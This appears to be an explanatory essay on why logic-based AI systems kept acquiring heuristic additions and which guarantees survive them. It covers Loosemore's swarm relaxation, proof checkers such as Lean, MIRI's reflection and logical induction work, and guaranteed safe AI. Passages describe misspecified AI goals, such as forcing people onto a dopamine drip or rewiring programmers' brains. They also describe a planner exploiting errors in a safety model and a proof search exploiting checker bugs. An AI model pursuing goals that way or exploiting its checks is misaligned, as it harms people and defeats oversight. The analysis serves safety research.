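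The critic conceded that a program that cannot search every plan has to approximate, and that good approximations rarely follow from the definition of the problem. An AGI would have to approximate at almost every step. The critic proposed using logic to define what counts as a right answer and experiments to find approximations that work. Richardson and Domingos worked in roughly this way with Markov logic. Its definition fixes the correct probabilities, and the researchers choose how to estimate them. Another reader pointed out that programmers have known since Turing that nobody can predict computation in general, yet they still write programs that work.

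Loosemore replied that he meant the tangled, nonlinear ways in which the low-level parts of any proposed AGI depend on one another, especially once the design includes how the system develops, and not difficult algorithms. On his view, a working intelligence might need a few mechanisms whose parameters have no meaning at the level of thoughts and concepts. These would be the most important fudge factors, because no amount of tuning would be enough without them, but nobody could deduce from theory that they were needed or explain afterwards why they worked.

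This is possible but hard to test, because Loosemore said that if he were right, researchers would never find clear evidence of the problem. They would go on starting projects, getting bogged down and blaming the difficulty of AI, as he thought they had for 50 years. Slow computers, too little knowledge and lack of money would produce the same history, so the record of failed projects is poor evidence for his explanation over the others. Webmind, for example, ran out of money, and Cyc's builders blamed the failures of earlier programs on a shortage of common-sense knowledge.

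Testing many designs is a sensible response in either case, but it gives a different kind of assurance. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below one in a thousand. The tests are weak evidence about cases unlike them.

### From rigid logic to sanity checks

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gave the designs he opposed a name, Canonical Logical AI. They have these features:

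- Atoms stand for things in the world, and rules determine how atoms combine into statements.
- Each statement can have a truth value of some kind, and the system derives new statements by rules that preserve truth.
- The atoms contain no active machinery that would make combinations of them behave unpredictably.
- Each atom has a clear meaning of its own.
- The system has explicit goals and a number for how desirable each state of the world is, and it tries to maximise that number.

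These conditions apply only to the core of the system, so other parts may use, for example, a neural network for vision. Few real projects meet all of the conditions. MYCIN and Cyc did not choose actions by maximising a number over states of the world, and OpenCog's constantly changing importance values are hard to reconcile with the third condition. The category is a simplified ideal, so a flaw in it is not necessarily a flaw in those systems.

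In Loosemore's short history of the additions, the simplest reasoning engine starts from axioms and adds only what it can prove. Since this is too rigid for real use, builders let the system retract statements, and they replace true and false with degrees of truth or probabilities. Engineers also add kludges that improve performance, without checking whether formal logic justifies them.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the same paper, Loosemore gives special weight to one kind of kludge, the sanity check. Suppose a delivery program runs out of time while planning a route and concludes that a van will cover 300 kilometres in an hour. A sanity check compares this conclusion with the program's information about vans and rejects it. The check is not part of the derivation, and the logic doesn't require it. But a program that cuts its searches short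 needs a check like this, because its conclusions may depend on where it stopped.

A check of this kind links one conclusion to the rest of the system's knowledge. Loosemore treats such links as weak constraints, small influences that others can outweigh, and thinks that AI systems improve as builders add more of them. His scale runs from rigid logic to what he calls swarm relaxation, in which all the reasoning consists of such checks. The atoms of a swarm relaxation system may have no clear individual meaning. They keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many constraints as possible. The system's goals depend on many constraints in the same way, so no single statement determines them.

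The scale helps show what the additions have in common, but it doesn't establish that the far end is best. A program that benefits from a hundred sanity checks may still need a derivation to apply them to. Loosemore's main evidence for the far end is human intelligence. In the 2014 paper, he counted about seven billion people as human-level systems of the swarm relaxation kind, and found none of the logical kind. This assumes that human thought is swarm relaxation throughout. He also acknowledged that nobody had built a complete AGI on this principle.

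### The interactive activation model

Loosemore's favourite working example was a program that recognises words. He said it replaced the usual step-by-step procedures with only weak constraints and worked better than any procedural program. McClelland and Rumelhart built it to explain a puzzle about reading, and described it in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (1981).

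People who see a word for a fraction of a second identify its letters more accurately than they identify a letter shown alone. Guessing does not explain this. In an experiment published in 1969, Gerald Reicher asked people to choose between two letters that would both complete a word, such as K or D after they saw WORK, and they were still more accurate with letters in words.

The model has three levels of units. The lowest level detects the short lines that make up letters, the middle level has a unit for every letter in each of four positions, and the top level has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter words. Units that support each other, such as those for an initial W and the word WORK, raise each other's activation, and units for competing words lower each other's.

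At each step, a unit adds up the influences on it to get its net input n. If n is positive, its activation a becomes

a + n(1 − a) − 0.07(a − r),

where r is its resting level. The last term makes activation decay, and the factor 1 − a stops it from rising above 1. Suppose that the four letters of WORK each have an activation of 0.5, that no other letters or words are active, and that the word's resting level is 0. Each letter contributes 0.07 × 0.5, so n is 0.14. The word's activation rises from 0 to 0.14 in the first step and, if the letters do not change, levels off at about 0.67.

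McClelland and Rumelhart gave the model a version of WORK in which the visible part of the last letter fitted both K and R. At first the two letters gained activation equally. But WORK was the only word that fitted everything visible. After about four steps, feedback from WORK began to push K above R, even though the program had no rule for preferring letters that make words.

The model also reproduced the advantage that people show. In these experiments, the letter appeared either in a word or among number signs:

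| Display | Letter appeared in | People correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bright, then a patterned mask | A word | 80% | 81% |
| Bright, then a patterned mask | Number signs | 65% | 66% |
| Dim, then a blank field | A word | 78% | 78% |
| Dim, then a blank field | Number signs | 73% | 68% |

McClelland and Rumelhart adjusted the display settings to make the model's overall accuracy about right, so the real test is the gap between words and number signs. The model matched people's 15-point gap for bright displays, but its gap for dim displays was 10 points, compared with 5 for people.

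The model also handled invented words. MAVE partly activates 16 real words, including *have*, *gave* and *save*, and their feedback strengthens the letters in MAVE, so the model needs no rules of pronunciation. It predicted that the L in the unpronounceable string SLNT would benefit as much as the L in SLET, because both strings resemble many words. A later experiment confirmed this prediction.

These results show that many small influences can produce behaviour that appears to follow rules. They don't show that the model was better than other programs, because McClelland and Rumelhart compared it with people. Some of the model's constraints are also strong. A feature that conflicts with a letter has 30 times as much influence as one that fits. Since a letter has only 14 features, one conflicting feature outweighs all the others combined.

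The model also had plenty of fudge factors. McClelland and Rumelhart describe a long search for parameter values that would let one model reproduce the results of many experiments. They chose a decay rate of 0.07 partly because it kept simulations short without making activations swing back and forth. They also wrote that the interactions were too complicated to analyze mathematically, so they relied on simulation. At that point, the model fitted Loosemore's argument very well.

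### A proof about the whole network

Mathematical analysis came later. In 1989 the psychologist Dominic Massaro showed that TRACE, a speech model of the same type, got the exact size of context effects wrong. In many experiments, context and sound act like independent pieces of evidence, but TRACE did not combine them that way. His criticism raised the possibility that any network in which words and letters influence each other would have the same fault.

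In *Stochastic Interactive Processes and the Effect of Context on Perception*, McClelland (1991) traced the fault to a different feature. The activations in these models followed fixed equations, and a separate formula converted them into the probabilities of different answers. When the input or the activations varied at random, simulations gave the right pattern under at least some conditions. He proved that the pattern holds quite generally for another version, in which units switch on and off with certain probabilities.

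McClelland, Mirman and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition*, describe another version that connects the network directly to Bayes' theorem. Only one word unit, and one letter unit in each position, can be on at a time. The connection strength between a word and a letter is the natural logarithm of the probability that the word would produce that letter. That probability is 0.9 for the correct letter and 0.004 for each of the others, to allow for errors. The network switches on a letter unit with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of that unit's net input.

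Suppose the unit for WORK is on and the visible features fit K and R equally well. The connections contribute ln 0.9 to K and ln 0.004 to R. Raising e to those powers gives 0.9 and 0.004. If K and R are the only candidates, the network therefore chooses K with a probability of 0.9 / 0.904, or 99.6%, which is also the probability given by Bayes' theorem.

The network then updates its word in the same way, then its letters again, and so on. A complete interpretation of the display is one word and four letters, so there are about 540 million possibilities. After enough updates, the network visits each of them with the probability that Bayes' theorem assigns to it. McClelland and colleagues checked this with a display that showed OOD in the last three positions and gave no information about the first letter. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the network chose F, G, H, M, W and the other letters with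 the frequencies predicted by the theorem, within sampling error.

The network is a counterexample to one of Loosemore's claims. In 2006 he imagined a complexity researcher saying that a system whose parts follow Bayesian rules and whose overall behaviour is also Bayesian would be unique, and that nobody in the field had ever seen one. The network's central idea comes from the Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski presented in 1983. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, adds that Judea Pearl had also given a provably valid method in which the levels of a model influence one another. McClelland blames the long dispute partly on psychologists, himself included, who had not kept up with computer science.

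The proof assumes that the connections contain the right probabilities, and the network reads only four-letter words. The network also does not form new concepts by interacting with a rich environment, which Loosemore had challenged his opponents to demonstrate. But the proof refutes the idea that proofs about parts can never carry over to a system whose parts all influence one another.

### An alternative without guarantees

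In online discussions of his essay, Loosemore accepted that swarm relaxation, a system built only from weak constraints, cannot come with mathematical guarantees of correct behaviour. He wrote that such a system might be far more reliable than any system that has them, but that its builders might never be able to prove it. His complaint about logical designs was therefore that they cannot provide the guarantees claimed for them, and he did not claim that swarm relaxation could.

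Loosemore expected concepts defined by many small constraints to be reliable, because a few faulty constraints could do little harm, just as a few molecules have little effect on the pressure of a gas. He said that such concepts would not produce nasty surprises even in unusual cases. A reader of the essay doubted this, because it depends on the errors being more or less independent.

The doubt is well founded. Suppose that a question is decided by a majority of 1,000 constraints, each of which is right 60% of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong is below one in a billion if their errors are independent, but 40% if they were all learned from the same misleading examples and are wrong in the same cases. MYCIN's certainty factors had the same weakness.

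The comparison with a gas also weakens his general argument. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules, even though nobody can track each one. If weak constraints behaved like molecules, someone could prove things about how large numbers of them behave.

Neural networks have since succeeded on a scale that logic-based AGI projects never reached, which supports Loosemore's view that a general system doesn't need a logical core. Most of them differ somewhat from what he described, because they don't work by letting their units settle into agreement. Neural networks also haven't solved the problem of guarantees.

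### Knowing what people meant

Loosemore's later papers were mainly about the dangers of AGI. Several writers had warned that an AGI with the goal of making people happy might force them all onto a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that such a machine is incoherent. It would know that its knowledge changes, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut searches short. Yet when its programmers said the plan resulted from a design mistake, it would continue as if its conclusions could not be wrong. He called this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a machine that ignored such a contradiction would have made too many other mistakes to become superintelligent.

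One reader of Loosemore's essay replied with an example in which programmers try to define benevolence and write a formula, B001, when they really want B002. A superintelligent machine may understand this perfectly, but its goal is still to maximise B001, and nothing in that goal gives it a reason to switch. In the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another reader suggested that the real issue was goal infallibility, meaning that a machine can doubt all its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken.

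This reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence. Evidence can count against a belief, which may be false, but not against a goal in the same way, because a goal is not a claim about the world. If a delivery program's goal is to use as little fuel as possible, learning that its owners wanted to save money does not change which route uses the least fuel. This knowledge affects the program's choice only if it was designed to give some weight to what the owners wanted.

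Loosemore thought that builders could easily provide this by adding code that compares each plan with the programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore objected that a machine required to ask before acting should also ask before rewiring anyone, and would skip this step only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else. That is a fair answer to this particular story, but it relies on the checking code working as intended, and Yudkowsky's point was that people can get that code wrong too. Another reader of Loosemore's essay argued that such stories are only illustrations, so blocking one kind of failure leaves many others.

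People also disagreed about whether anyone held the doctrine. One reader said that Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser did not believe it at all. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Loosemore answered that Steve Omohundro, who had written about the drives of future AIs, had readily agreed at a workshop that the doctrine was implicit in the systems they were all discussing.

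Loosemore ended by predicting that a logical AGI would notice the contradiction in its design, recommend rebuilding itself as a swarm relaxation system, and give the checking code the final decision on every plan. He concluded that even the worst-designed logical AGI would therefore never become dangerous in the ways people feared. But he derived this prediction about a whole AGI's behaviour from a description of its parts, which nobody can do if his 2006 argument is right.

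## Which guarantees survive which additions

Whether an addition removes a guarantee depends on which guarantee the builder wants. Four kinds come up in the arguments over logic-based AI:

1. Soundness: every conclusion follows from the premises.
2. Coherence: the beliefs fit together, so that a single assignment of truth values or probabilities could contain them all.
3. Improvement: the beliefs become more accurate as the program gets more time or evidence.
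4. Bounded action: what the program does stays within stated limits.

A system can have one of these guarantees without the others. For example, a heater with a fuse has the fourth but no beliefs, and a program can draw only sound conclusions yet never reach the one it needs. The table gives the conditions, if any, under which each guarantee survives each addition.

| Addition | Soundness | Coherence | Improvement | Bounded action |
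|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty numbers | If the arithmetic fits their definition | If someone checks the numbers together | No | No |
| Default rules | Only in a weaker sense | Within one extension | No | No |
| Fuzzy truth values | In a fuzzy logic with a sound proof system | As degrees of truth only | No | In simple controllers |
| Independence assumptions | If stated as premises | In a belief network | If the assumption is true | If the assumption is true |
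| Attention | With sound, monotonic rules | No | If no needed step waits forever | If waiting is safe |

Certainty numbers can be sound, as in Nilsson's probabilistic logic, where the range of 0.5 to 0.8 for a late bus follows from the premises. MYCIN's formulas for combining factors, however, contradicted the factors' definition. Coherence has to be checked separately, because a doctor can assign two factors that each look reasonable but together push a disease's probability above 1. Attaching a number to a rule also doesn't make the number more accurate over time, and MYCIN's factors stayed the same however many patients it had seen. A program that acts on beliefs with a certainty of 0.9 will sometimes act on a false one.

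Default rules give up soundness in the classical sense, since "Tweety is a bird" can be true when "Tweety flies" is false. Answer set programming offers a weaker form of soundness, in which a conclusion only has to belong to an answer set. Each extension in default logic is consistent if the premises are, but a program that mixes two extensions can derive both that Dick is a pacifist and that he is not. New evidence can make a default reasoner less accurate. If Fred speaks Spanish at home, adding the fact that he lives in Vitoria makes Cyc withdraw the true conclusion that he does. Acting on defaults can also fail, since a van that crosses every bridge not known to be closed may reach one whose closure nobody reported.

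Many fuzzy logics have sound proof systems for their own truth values. These values are coherent as degrees of truth but not as probabilities, because the minimum rule gives "heads and tails" a value of 0.5 for a single toss, when its probability is 0. No rule of fuzzy logic makes a starting value, such as 0.5 for Ann's height, more accurate over time. A fuzzy controller can still guarantee a limit on its actions. The heater with settings of 500 and 2,000 watts always uses a weighted average of them, so its power stays within that range even if every degree of truth is wrong. Guaranteeing a limit on the room's temperature would require a model of the room.

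An independence assumption preserves soundness if the builder lists it among the premises. In a belief network it also preserves coherence, because the tables define a single set of probabilities. But if the assumption is false, the conclusions can be wrong. Suppose that ten newspapers copy one report, which by itself doubles the odds of a flood. A program that treats them as independent multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and each extra newspaper increases the error. Safety calculations can go wrong in the same way. Two brakes that each fail on one trip in a thousand will both fail on one in a million if the failures are independent, but on one in a thousand if every failure comes from a leak that disables both.

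Attention preserves soundness if the rules are sound and monotonic, because it changes only the order in which the program applies them. More time then adds only conclusions that follow from the premises, and the program will find every conclusion it can derive if it eventually takes every available step. NARS and OpenCog don't guarantee that they will take every step, because they delete items to save space. Attention cannot preserve coherence, because a program may raise its belief in a flood before it applies the rule that should lower its belief that the bridge is open. A van that moves only after the program proves the bridge is open stays within its limits however badly attention works, provided that it can wait safely.

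### A small error at the cut-off

MYCIN's cut-off turned a graded belief into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a program orders a treatment only if a diagnosis scores above 0.2, and the score is the product of two factors. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.41, the score is 0.205 and the program orders the treatment. If the second factor is 0.39 instead, the score falls to 0.195 and the program does nothing. Few doctors could say whether 0.41 or 0.39 is right, so an error too small for anyone to notice can reverse the decision.

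Moving the cut-off just moves the problem to other patients. But a builder can prove that if the first factor is exact and the second may be wrong by up to 0.02, the error cannot change the decision unless the second factor lies within 0.02 of 0.4. Longer chains need wider margins, because five factors that are each 5% too high make the product about 28% too high. When Clancey and Cooper rounded MYCIN's factors, the therapy rarely changed, which suggests that few of their ten cases lay near a cut-off, though other cases still might.

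### Untrusted search, trusted checker

One design, which divides the program in two, escapes the general criticism that fudge factors destroy guarantees. The first part searches for proofs by any method, including activation levels, random choices and arbitrary time limits. The second part, the checker, accepts a finished proof only if every line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference.

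If the checker is correct, everything it accepts follows from the premises, however the search was done. A badly tuned search will propose faulty proofs, which the checker rejects, or find no proof. Fudge factors in the search can therefore make the system slower or incomplete, but not unsound. Loosemore's premise that nobody can predict the whole system may still be true of this design, since nobody can say in advance which theorems it will find. The guarantee still holds because it covers only what the checker accepts.

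The idea of trusting only a small kernel is about half a century old. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) recounts that Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that only a small kernel, containing the rules of inference, could create an object of type "theorem". All other code had to call the kernel to apply a rule. Lean, a more recent proof assistant and programming language, has a small trusted kernel that checks complete records of proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, consider this a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

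In 2026 AI models used the design on a very large scale. Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A few days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, although such methods exist for the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the Lean code certifies these proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP also passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*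 (2026).

A language model is very far from a clean formalism because its behaviour depends on a vast number of values fitted to data, but none of those values can make an accepted proof unsound.

### What a Lean check leaves open

The checker guarantees the formal statement, which may differ from the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but no correct checker would accept a proof of it.

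OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its October 2026 mathematical results. A Xena post reports that in about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Some theorems have statements that are themselves hard to check. The AI-written statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

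The formal version of a proof can also differ from the written one. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports Hansen's view that the code contains a solution, but a different one.

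The checker may also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker with an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, stresses that the fault was in the code, not in Lean's underlying theory. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug.

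Paulson saw this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. But according to de Moura, when an AI specialised in security then helped to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, nanoda caught every one. A second checker therefore helps, unless a single proof can exploit faults in both it and the kernel. A powerful search makes such faults more dangerous, because it may find them.

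Lean's developers responded with more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, lists the remaining assumptions. Set theory must be consistent, and the compiler and runtime must work correctly. The official kernel also checked the proof. To guard against compiler faults, the developers translated the program into Rust so that users can run both versions.

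### From theorems to actions

Suppose a delivery program may send a van over a bridge only after a checker accepts a proof that the bridge will hold. The proof assumes that the van weighs 3 tonnes, that the bridge can carry 5, and that a bridge holds any load below its limit. The conclusion follows trivially from these premises, but the bridge could still collapse if a flood has weakened it or if the scales read 3 tonnes too low.

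The checker cannot detect this, because it only compares lines of a proof with one another. Someone or something must first turn sensor readings into premises, usually by estimating probabilities, assuming that nothing unusual has happened, and leaving out most of the world. The premises then contain the fudge factors that the checker kept out of the proof.

A mathematician can also leave a conjecture unproved for a century, but a self-driving car cannot stop on a motorway to wait for a proof that changing lanes is safe. Stopping is itself an action with consequences, so a system that acts only with proof needs an alternative already known to be safe.

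Actions that continue over time also raise problems of self-reference. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which a program must press a button on some day but can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself. If the program trusts everything that tomorrow's version could prove, it may conclude that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later one does, and so do nothing today. If every later version reasons the same way, the button is never pressed.

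The obvious remedy is for a program to trust its successor less, for instance by demanding a proof that whatever the successor proves is true. The program would then have to make each successor weaker than itself, because a theorem of Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove this about itself in general, only about weaker systems.

### Probabilistic reflection

At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop on this obstacle, Paul Christiano proposed replacing truth with probability. Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, shows that a language can still contain a function for the probabilities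 of its own sentences.

Write P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ. The central requirement is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If a reasoner's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does. The sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" seems to make this impossible. The sentence is true if the reasoner assigns it 29% and false if the reasoner assigns it 30%, so a reasoner who knew the exact figure would have to change it.

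Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains how a reasoner can consistently assign 30% to a sentence that is true only if its own probability is under 30%. The reasoner knows the probability it has assigned only to within an arbitrarily small margin. It is certain that the figure is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly under 30% and a 70% chance that it isn't. The sentence therefore has a 30% chance of being true, which matches the probability the reasoner assigned.

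To prove that a suitable P exists for all sentences at once, Christiano and colleagues take any coherent assignment of probabilities and consider the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form above about that assignment. A fixed-point theorem then implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly.

The proof shows that such probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them, so nobody could run this theory as a program. Nobody had shown that it solved the original problem of trusting a successor, either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a further difficulty, that coherent probabilities can still lead to a bad choice. Let G be the statement "my probability for G is below 10%". A program must choose between option A, which pays 10 if G is false and nothing if it is true, and option B, which pays 5. The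 probability of G is 10%, which would make A worth 9. But if the program is certain that it won't choose A, coherence barely restricts the probability it assigns to G given that it does choose A. That probability could be above 50%, which would make A worth less than 5 and lead the program to choose B.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory has another problem when applied to limited reasoners. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit breaks this rule. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, therefore look for a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

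"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner sets its prices, while a slow process proves more theorems and reveals which shares pay. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

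For example, suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader can sell one share for each digit and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average gain of 20 cents a share. The profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient method can exploit, the inductor's prices must approach 10 cents.

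Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard. It pools more and more trading strategies, limits their budgets, and sets prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. They prove that its beliefs become coherent in the limit, that it learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual cases, and that it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. So it has a version of the second and third guarantees without requiring unlimited computing power on any day.

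The standard constrains the reasoner only in the limit. If the prices for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary ones, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days allows only finite losses. The standard therefore guarantees nothing about what the reasoner believes on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has only poor bounds on how fast it learns. It also makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next, so it doesn't replace the attention mechanisms of NARS or OpenCog.

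### Why MIRI studied logic

MIRI did not expect anyone to build an AGI this way. Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that "practical advanced AI systems will almost certainly not be logic-based" in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016), a reply to referees who had assessed three MIRI papers for a funder.

Soares gave two main reasons for using logic anyway. First, any AGI will be uncertain about things it could work out in principle but has no time to work out, such as what a long program will do. Second, logic already has well-developed tools for stating such claims, which makes it the simplest setting for a theory of this uncertainty. MIRI wanted that theory because Soares doubted that people could make an AGI's reasoning reliable without understanding the principles behind it.

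One referee thought that real agents would be heuristic reasoners, using logic when it helped, and would probably never meet these obstacles. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to study the ideal method, but it doesn't show that the heuristics in real systems approximate it. Soares largely agreed with the referees that nobody was likely to prove strong claims about the systems people would actually build.

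Another referee questioned whether such theorems concern safety. A guarantee that a predictor will eventually notice every pattern of some kind describes how powerful the predictor is. A system that misses such a pattern could still be safe if it reports its uncertainty accurately. The objection is fair, and it applies to the third guarantee in general, because a program can improve its beliefs forever without any limit on its actions.

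### Guaranteed safe AI

More recent proposals aim directly at bounded action, an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues named guaranteed safe AI in 2024. Their designs have a model of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof about the AI's behaviour. The proof may be quantitative, showing for example that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below one in a million according to the model. The AI that proposes actions can be a neural network that nobody understands, just as the search for a theorem can use any method.

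The case for these proposals became stronger in 2026 because AI made proofs about real software much easier to produce. In a March talk, *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI without special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib to Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input, which testing cannot do. Another talk called *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a project, announced in April by the messaging service Signal and two partners, to verify Signal's protocol and its implementation. More than 100 million people depend on that protocol.

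Software suits the method because the model can be small and accurate. A few exact definitions can state that a compression program should return the original file after decompression. For an AI that acts more widely, most of the difficulty lies in the model and the specification. The Lean results give some idea of how hard the specification may be. If experts have trouble confirming that thousands of lines define the right mathematical groups, they will have more trouble confirming a definition of harm.

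Possible errors in the model also limit how much a proved bound can reduce the bound on total risk. The total chance of harm is at most the chance that the model is wrong plus the chance of harm if it is right. With a proved bound of one in a million and a 1% chance of a serious error in the model, the best total bound is about 1%. Reducing the proved figure to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

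A powerful planner can make this worse. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as safe. A plan chosen at random then has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. But if the planner considers 10,000 independent plans, it will almost certainly find at least one, and it will choose that plan if the same error also makes the plan look cheaper or faster. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers in a similar way, by relying on exactly what they failed to check.

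Supporters can reply that engineers already depend on models with limits, and that writing a model down lets other people test and correct it. A builder can have the system fall back on a simple action, such as slowing down, whenever observations stop fitting the model. These replies are convincing for a warehouse robot, whose owners control its surroundings and can stop it safely. They are much weaker for an AI that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice, because its effects depend on how people respond, and nobody has a model of people accurate enough to prove a small bound.

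## Why the additions kept coming

MYCIN, Cyc, NARS and OpenCog had different builders and different aims, yet each needed numbers, rules or limits that plain logic does not supply. There are at least five explanations for this, and each one predicts when a program could do without such additions:

| Explanation | A program should need no additions if |
|---|---|
| The world is vague and full of exceptions | its subject has exact rules, as mathematics does |
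| Exact reasoning costs too much | its problems are small or its computer is fast enough |
| People cannot supply consistent numbers | it learns its numbers from data |
| Demonstrations reward quick repairs | its builders are theorists with nothing to demonstrate |
| Hand-chosen symbols are the wrong units | it learns its own way of representing the world |

### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott, who had worked on the logical approach himself, proposed a further diagnosis. He had helped invent one of the logics for rules with exceptions, and he and Hanks had found the Yale shooting problem. In a review of McDermott's critique, Reichgelt (1987) lists him with McCarthy and Patrick Hayes among the logicists, who wanted to write a program's knowledge in logic.

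McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, traced the movement to Hayes's 1978 proposal that researchers write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic without first writing programs to use it. As McDermott reconstructed the argument, programs need a lot of knowledge, and their builders have to represent it in some notation. They can and should write it down before they write the program. The notation needs a semantics, and the only candidate was Alfred Tarski's account of when a statement is true.

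The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that much of thought is deduction. Without a running program, the main way to check a set of statements is to see what follows from them. McDermott had come to believe that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In one of his examples, a person sees an empty soda cup and infers a cause. Someone may have drunk the soda or spilled it, so no single cause follows deductively from the empty cup.

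McDermott then examined and rejected six defences of the logicist position. One was to add a metatheory, a set of statements about how to use the other statements. He thought there was nothing to say about metatheories in general and too much to say about any particular one. He argued that if a metatheory could do anything at all, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

On this view, the additions kept coming because builders were using deduction for tasks that are not deductive, such as weighing evidence or choosing what to think about. This explanation fits certainty factors, defaults and attention equally well. It doesn't include a replacement for deduction, though, and McCarthy complained that McDermott had left the alternatives undefined.

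### The replies

In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared McDermott's situation to that of a disillusioned Communist who becomes more anti-Communist than any conservative, but thought McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type. Other replies accepted much of the critique.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deduction. He thought the logicists were wrong to treat reasoning as part of the structure of a program's beliefs, because reasoning is something the program does. Beliefs alone do not determine which inferences are worth making, so two agents with the same beliefs can differ in intelligence if they want different things. Doyle therefore treated a default as a preference for a certain assumption. A program can compute with such preferences, whereas the consistency test in nonmonotonic logic is uncomputable.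 He still wanted builders to specify knowledge before programming, as long as they specified preferences and plans as well as facts.

Doyle's account helps explain why attention is needed, since no set of beliefs implies what to think about next. But the builder still has to find the preferences, and most of the fudge factors were in those preferences.

In *Logic in AI*, an unpublished draft, McCarthy (1986) said that he was not discouraged and had never expected the work to be easy. He was optimistic because of nonmonotonic reasoning, which researchers had barely begun to explore. He added that he would carry on even if things were as bad as McDermott said, largely because logic was what he knew how to do.

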